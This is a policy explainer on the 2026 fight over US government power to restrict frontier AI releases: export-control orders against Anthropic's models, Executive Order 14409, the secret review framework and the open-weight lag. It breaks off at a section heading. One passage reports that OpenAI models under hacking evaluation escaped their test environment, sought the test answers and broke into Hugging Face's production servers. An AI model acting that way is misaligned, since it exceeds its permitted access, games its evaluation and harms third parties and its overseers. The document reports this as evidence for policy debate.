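# Government power to restrict the release of frontier AI models: its limits and the role of Congress

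## What it means to restrict a frontier model, and who decides now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so the standard rises whenever someone builds a better one. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models, as do Chinese companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Until 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves when to launch a model and who could use it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department relied on export controls because Congress had passed no statute written for stopping an AI model.

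Here, a restriction order means any government order that stops, delays or narrows access to a model, before or after its public launch. Such orders raise two questions: how far the power should reach (to which models and users, for how long, on what evidence), and who outside the executive branch, if anyone, should check it. People can agree on the first and still disagree on the second. Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day it shut the models down, but endorsed a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, also accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants that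 power to be subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

The events behind the dispute took place over eight months. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of such models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June. On 26 June the department let a small group use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. In early August it reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review,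 which it did not publish. On 29 September a presidential directive told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The News International reported in *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026), and by late November the government's AI testing centre had a new name to match.

### How a model reaches its users

Training gives a developer the model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so a government's ability to restrict it depends a good deal on where the weights are.

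With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests to those servers and receive answers. Anthropic offered Fable 5 this way, through its own services and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To withdraw a hosted model, the developer stops answering requests. Anthropic received the Commerce order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the same day that it was removing access.

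Hosting also allows finer adjustments. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stopped the technique that had alarmed officials in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could apply the classifier to every user without anyone having to install anything. However, it could not sort users by nationality, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the model.

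An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. On 16 June, four days after the Commerce order, the Chinese company Z.ai published one called GLM-5.2. American government testers later assessed it, but no finding could have undone the release. Each downloaded copy runs on its owner's machine without contacting Z.ai. A government can punish the publisher or press websites to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them will still have them and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A restriction on an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication to do much good.

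Developers can also give a model to chosen partners first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it was offering the same model to approved customers. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

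One model can also become two products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has heavy safeguards and is meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to vetted defenders. When Commerce partly relented on 26 June, it let Mythos back first, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Allowing the less guarded product first makes sense because the danger depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. An order that named only the underlying model would not account for who uses it.

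### Four kinds of restriction

Officials worried about a model can delay its launch, recall it after release, bar foreigners from using it, or choose who gets early access. The administration did some version of all four in June 2026.

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back from the public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It received permission for a broad launch twelve days later. The offices had made a request rather than issued a restriction order, a distinction that would matter in a court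 challenge.

Recalling a model is harsher than blocking its release, because people have already begun to rely on it. Anthropic complained that officials were recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But if the government could act only before launch, it could not respond to problems discovered later. Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Amazon researchers still got around them, and the government received the report of this, which prompted the order, only after the model was released. Whether the finding was serious is a separate question, and Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same things.

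The June order formally applied only to foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic, but it led to the model being recalled for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials intended this all along and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could not comply any other way. That is an inference about motive, and the effect would have been the same if nobody in the department had considered it.

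The last kind, choosing who gets early access, is easy to overlook because it can look like a courtesy to the developer. Under Executive Order 14409, the government and a participating developer select "trusted partners" together. OpenAI also shared the names of its GPT-5.6 preview customers with the government. Early access to a model that finds security holes is very valuable to a bank or a software company, so officials who help pick the recipients can grant favours as well as withhold a product.

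### Testing and licensing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The office now appears under a new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but nearly everything written about the June events uses the older one. By 5 May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can assess a model's underlying capabilities.

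In this sort of testing, CAISI tells the developer and other agencies what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. Licensing gives officials a veto, because nobody may release or export a model without prior government approval. If an agency is slow or undecided, a developer with a testing agreement can launch anyway, but one who needs a licence has to wait. Licensing also means that somebody has to persuade the government that the model is safe enough, whereas without it the government would have to show that the model was dangerous.

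President Trump's Executive Order 14409 is, on its face, a testing arrangement. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the scheme as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

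Critics reply that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The terms on which Commerce lifted its controls give this argument some support. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its present and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company fell short. Those terms look much more like the conditions of a licence than the results of a test. Still, they applied to one company after one order, and they fall short of a rule that every developer must ask permission.

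### Who decides now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's codebreaking and electronic intelligence service. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A frontier model could therefore lead the world in biology and still not be covered.

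What these agencies may do depends on where their authority comes from. A statute needs a vote of both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override. It binds the president as well as the companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It needs no vote, but it can rely only on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already provide, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on the first day of his second term.

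Agency action is a department's use of powers that Congress has delegated to it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Without public rulemaking, it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can act quickly this way and need not explain much. The Commerce letter of 12 June took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern.

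Congressional oversight is how Congress monitors and corrects the executive's use of such powers. Committees hold hearings, demand documents and question officials. Congress can also withhold money, rewrite the statute, or pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which rejects an executive action unless the president vetoes the resolution and Congress fails to override the veto. Most oversight happens after the executive has acted, and it depends on members wanting to do it. By late summer several senators had written to the administration with questions about the unpublished framework. The Congressional Research Service had meanwhile set out a larger choice for Congress between continuing to rely on voluntary review and requiring some models to be tested before release.

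Courts can also check the executive when somebody sues. One doctrine that may help a developer is the strong presumption against prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication.

### Two meanings of "release"

When AI companies say they are releasing a model, they mean that customers can start using it or that anyone can download it. Export law defines release differently. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or learns of it in conversation or writing. If this happens inside the United States, BIS treats it as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the employer has exported it to Canada. BIS explains in *Deemed Exports* that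 the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

So a release in the legal sense can take place between two colleagues in an office, without any launch. It is far from clear that the legal definition covers launching a hosted model to millions of people abroad without showing them its source code or weights. BIS also leaves most published software outside its regulations, so a developer may need a licence to show a program to one foreign employee but not to publish it online for everyone.

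## Arguments for and against giving government this power

One argument for letting a government stop a release is that a model can harm people who have no part in its sale. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the loss, although it never bought the model or agreed to its terms. The developer and the customer may both gain from the sale, so neither has much reason to consider the hospital's loss. Courts could make the developer pay afterwards, but the damage from a large enough attack could cost more than the company is worth, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

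Competition also discourages caution. A company that spends two extra months on safety work may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and its caution then protects nobody, because the rival's model is on sale anyway. Every company might prefer that all of them wait, but no company can arrange that alone, whereas a government can. This argument supports a rule that covers every developer, but it lends little support to an order against just one.

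Some harms are also permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and withdrawing a hosted model won't recover data already stolen with it. If compensation can't repair the damage, it makes more sense to act before release.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million. In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reports that sceptics had noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested both models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute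 began tracking it in 2023. The sceptics can therefore make a good case that Mythos Preview was not unique, but they have much weaker grounds for calling it harmless.

The danger became less hypothetical in July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was not supposed to give them direct internet access. The models went looking for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them.

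The incident is strong evidence that current models can break into a real company's systems without a person directing each step, but it is weaker evidence for a veto over releases. The models did this during internal testing, and one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment. To prevent accidents like these, a government would need rules about how companies contain unreleased models.

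Evidence about criminals emerged in the autumn. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

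Blocking a new American model would have done little to stop those attacks, because the criminals already had what they needed. But the NCSC's account does support the more general worry that people will misuse hacking ability once it is cheap and easy to get, which makes the abilities of the next models more important. On 1 December the agency reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Some people who were relaxed about these risks have begun to reconsider. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the risks started to materialise in October with a wave of serious software flaws.

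### Amodei's proposal

The idea of licensing frontier models dates back to at least 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, included it among the ways a government might enforce safety standards. Anthropic preferred transparency laws at the time because it was not yet clear what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have required the wrong things.

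By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a powerful model if an assessment showed unacceptable risks, and to be able to reverse a release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. It proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

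Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Amodei saw that officials could abuse such a power. He would confine it to the four listed dangers, so an administration could not lawfully block a model because it disliked the model's political answers. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but did not specify them. The outside assessment would help prevent abuse, because officials would need somebody else's finding before they could act. It would help less if the tester were a government agency or a private firm whose business depended on government authorisation.

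The Commerce Department's order came days after the essay. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that an export letter without standards, based on disputed technical facts, was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. If Washington was going to switch frontier models on and off, he wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

Amodei has an obvious interest here, since Anthropic could afford the testing more easily than a new competitor could. But he acknowledges a weakness in his idea. Anthropic found with its voluntary safety policy that requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are left out entirely. Congress would find it much harder to fix this in a statute than a company would in its own policy. Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify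 that risk. His view is plausible for hacking but harder to judge for loss of control.

### Objections to any veto

Turner Loesel (2026) made the plainest case against giving the government this power a month before the June order. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, he argued that a light review tends to turn into licensing. He cited China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. Loesel feared that an American administration could likewise begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask a company why its model disagreed with federal policy. He wanted developers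 to keep sharing models voluntarily with CAISI, which would require no new law.

Voluntary sharing works well as long as developers act on bad results. If a developer launches a model despite them, Loesel's scheme gives the government no way to stop it. In June, the administration used export controls to stop a model without a licensing statute. This is a serious problem for Loesel's position, because the government may improvise a power that the law doesn't give it explicitly.

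The libertarian Cato Institute came close to saying this after the June events. It expects any agency with a veto to bring regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty, and it thinks pre-approval like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines is a poor way to govern AI. Yet it judged the administration's informal approach worse in some respects, because companies had no public standard to meet and no proper way to contest a decision. Its position is still quite far from Loesel's, since it asked Congress for a statutory regime limited to significant risks, with constitutional checks on the regulators.

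Capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so they would probably have a lot of influence over the tests. They could also absorb costs that would put a smaller competitor out of business. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework address the problem of costs by exempting small companies, but they do not limit large developers' influence over the tests. They would also exempt a dangerous model if its developer had built it cheaply.

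The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, objected that Commerce had applied its controls to a company already out of favour with the president. It warned that any future administration could use the same tool against a lab it found inconvenient. Supporters can reply that a statute would name the permissible grounds for a veto and require evidence from outside the government. Those limits would make a pretext easier to expose, but officials who wanted to punish a company could still search hard for a security flaw in its model and ignore the same flaw in other companies' models.

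A restriction also takes a model away from people who would use it for defence. According to the R Street Institute, a security researcher who saw the findings behind the June order said the testers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask, and she called the government's response an own goal. The usual reply is to keep the model available to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But it is hard to know in advance which defenders will need it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used open models that it ran itself, including a Chinese one, to investigate its break-in. OpenAI added the company to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

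The remaining objection is that restrictions could push other countries toward Chinese models. The R Street Institute argued that the June order showed other countries they could lose American models at any time and without explanation, which gave them a reason to build their own or find other suppliers. One alternative is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis when it appeared in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, on 58. Kimi also cost half as much as Opus 5.5.

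Loesel's own account of Chinese approvals, however, is evidence that Chinese developers don't launch whatever they like. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Few foreign customers would switch suppliers over a hold of known length that applied to every American developer. They would have better reason to leave if models kept disappearing without warning, which was the R Street Institute's main complaint.

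### How much time a restriction buys

An American order restricting a model's release can only delay the spread of its abilities, because the makers of open-weight models keep catching up. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download an equivalent without safeguards.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached a given open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months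 earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Suppose a company is ready to launch a model today and an open-weight equivalent will appear in L days. If the government holds the launch for H days, the public gets the model's capabilities when the hold ends or the equivalent arrives, whichever comes first. The hold therefore delays public access by the smaller of H and L.

| Estimate of the open-weight lag | Time a 30-day hold buys | Time an indefinite hold buys |
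|---|---|---|
| Overall: 93 days (Raschka) | 30 days, about a third of the lag | 93 days |
| Hacking: 6 to 7 months (Barry) | 30 days, about a sixth or a seventh of the lag | 6 to 7 months |

On either estimate, a 30-day hold delays access to the model's capabilities by the full 30 days. When the hold ends, the closed model goes on sale with its safeguards in place, and it takes about another two months (five to six for hacking) before an equivalent model without safeguards is available. An indefinite hold delays access for longer, but only until the open-weight model arrives. After that, law-abiding customers still can't use the American model, while an attacker can download one that is about as good.

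The June order, which lasted 18 days, allows a check on these numbers. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated attacks, the first open-weight model to do so. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 145 days after the order. If Commerce had never lifted its ban on Mythos 5, the ban would have kept that level of hacking ability out of open circulation for a little under five months.

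All these estimates are rough. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. That makes the lag about six months overall and four in hacking, whereas in the table the hacking lag is the longer of the two. In July AISI put the hacking lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On the index that Willison cited, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro was hardly behind. Anyone setting the length of a hold should expect the true lag to be perhaps half or double the estimate.

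The calculation also assumes that open-weight developers progress at the same speed whether or not the closed model is on sale. Some developers train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. A hold would slow them down, so it would gain more time than the table shows. However, the table also assumes that a launch gives attackers everything the model can do. A hosted model with good safeguards gives them less, so the benefit of delaying it is smaller than the table shows.

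Even a short delay can be useful to people who already have the model, and Glasswing's partners made good use of their first two months. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far in June when it concluded in its title that restricting a closed model hardly matters if open models are so close behind. But defenders may have little time, because a flaw is open to attack until the repair reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October finding by Epoch AI researchers that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A hold is therefore most useful when defenders keep their access. The June order at first shut them out too, so they could not use the models to prepare during the delay.

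When the government bans one company's model, the ban's effect depends more on the nearest rival than on how far open-weight models lag behind. If another American company already sells a model that is just as capable and just as easy to misuse, an attacker can switch to it the same day. The ban does not delay the attacker, however long it lasts, and the company loses its customers to the rival. The R Street Institute made this complaint about the June order because the technique that had alarmed officials also worked on GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. A ban on a single model makes sense only if that model is well ahead of its rivals or has much weaker safeguards. To establish either, officials would have to test it against the models that remain available. The Cato Institute says the government justified its June controls with verbal evidence, without a report of an expert evaluation.

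## Voluntary review before release, and how it came to bind

Officials can compare a new model with its rivals before it goes on sale only if the developer gives them early access. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invited developers to do so voluntarily, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. But by the end of June, OpenAI had delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and by late summer critics were calling the arrangement a licensing system.

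### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA) 60 days to build the review. They had to develop the classified test of models' hacking ability that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

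The voluntary framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the framework provides for 30 days of government access and a joint choice of trusted partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, and there is no limit on how long the partners may have it before the public does. Journalists, including Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. But a developer could spend a month with the government and two more with partners and still follow the order. The order also has no rule for disagreements about a partner or for bad test results, so it would not prevent a developer with an alarming result from launching.

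Section 3(c) is the disclaimer that the administration cites whenever someone accuses it of licensing. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 to create one, but they keep any powers they have from other sources, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' legal authority. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the wording, though developers understandably felt misled. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c).

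Trump's advisers had argued for weeks about how far to go. In early May they were considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before sale, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, which is close to what Trump eventually signed. He was going to sign an earlier draft, which provided for a 90-day review, on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the June order as a scaled-back version of that draft, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. Both could be right if the main change was to cut the review from 90 days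 to 30.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. Axios reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to around 20. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model's capability was "Mythos-like".

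OpenAI's own assessment had not stopped it from planning a public launch. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) therefore rated its hacking ability below the level the company classes as critical. The government had no public threshold for comparison, and its classified one was not due until 1 August. So officials asked for the first restriction of this kind before the review meant to inform such requests existed.

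Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the first customers. OpenAI announced that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Quartz (2026), however, Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time, which would mean that OpenAI did not have the final choice. The memo is probably the better guide, since the company wrote its public statement knowing that officials would read it. Even in public, OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement, calling the limited preview a short-term step and saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

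CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." By this account, each company decides when to launch a model and how widely. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's wish for approval from across the government. The official's account would be formally true if OpenAI could have ignored the request and launched anyway, but OpenAI did not try.

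### Who chooses the early users

About a week later, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's approval for the lists of companies that got early access to their most capable models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme called Daybreak. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating access, and one source expected a new programme called Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of access.

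The White House launched Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, but that clause gives it no role in deciding who may use a model. The order provides for choosing partners only in section 3, under which developers "collaborate" with the government to select them. If Gold Eagle can veto a proposed partner, its role goes beyond the collaboration described in section 3.

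An official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies participate voluntarily. CNBC's sources, however, had described government approval of the partners, which the denial does not address. A government can choose who gets a model first without deciding whether it is released. The evidence for a general veto is still weak, because it comes from a couple of anonymous people describing a programme in its first week. The GPT-5.6 preview is better evidence of what officials were willing to ask for in a single case.

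### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies went to the White House to go through it. Forlini heard that they were reviewing a "current draft" and that there might be another meeting, so the framework may not have been finished. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

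Three people familiar with the policy told reporters that it would not apply to open-weight models, which is a large exemption (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Two possible practical reasons are that the best closed models are ahead of the open ones and that a Chinese publisher would be unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. But review before release is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. An American developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Few would do so with their best model, since they make their money by charging for access, but a company that makes its money from chips or advertising might.

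The secrecy has drawn objections from both left and right. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to ask the president to publish the framework. They included the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have to withhold some portions for national security, but does not accept withholding the standards, requirements and structure of the review. The signatories also argued that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

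The coalition was right to separate the framework from the test. The benchmarking process is classified under the order, sensibly, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The order does not describe the framework as classified. The administration could publish who is eligible, how long each stage lasts and how it picks partners without revealing any test questions.

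Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions, because they can plan a launch around rules that smaller competitors have to guess. Gold reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, and Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, noted the advantage this gives incumbents. Forlini's sources did place a variety of smaller companies at the August meeting, so the exclusion was probably not complete. By 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that presumably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

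Later launches are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September. An outsider cannot tell from the launch alone whether Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed a review, fell below the threshold, or came from a developer that declined to take part. With published rules, customers and competitors could at least check whether the government treated these companies alike.

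### What the testers can manage

The order gives CAISI no extra money or staff, and barely gives it a role. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies the three lead departments must consult. In practice, though, CAISI tested GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear what resources the technical work will need or which organisations should do it. It also warned that a review might be too short to find the risks.

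The review schedule could be tight. Between 9 June and 9 September, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and then Astra, and Google announced 3.5 Flash Cyber. A single team that spent the full 30 days on each of those four launches would have needed 120 days but had only 92. CAISI can run several reviews at once, and some of these models may not have met the threshold. But each parallel review needs its own experts, and the companies being tested are trying to hire the same people.

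Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in Nvidia A100s, on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. To repeat that in 30 days, a tester would have to run about 970 of those chips continuously. Nobody would expect CAISI to repeat all of it, and a small team with a good idea can find what a large automated search missed. Still, government testers will depend heavily on the developer's own results and staff, as they did when OpenAI's experts came to Washington. Weak testing also makes a veto unreliable. Officials who can't tell whether a model is safe may approve it anyway or delay it until they feel more comfortable, and the developer can't know in advance which they will do.

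### The Super Intelligence Force

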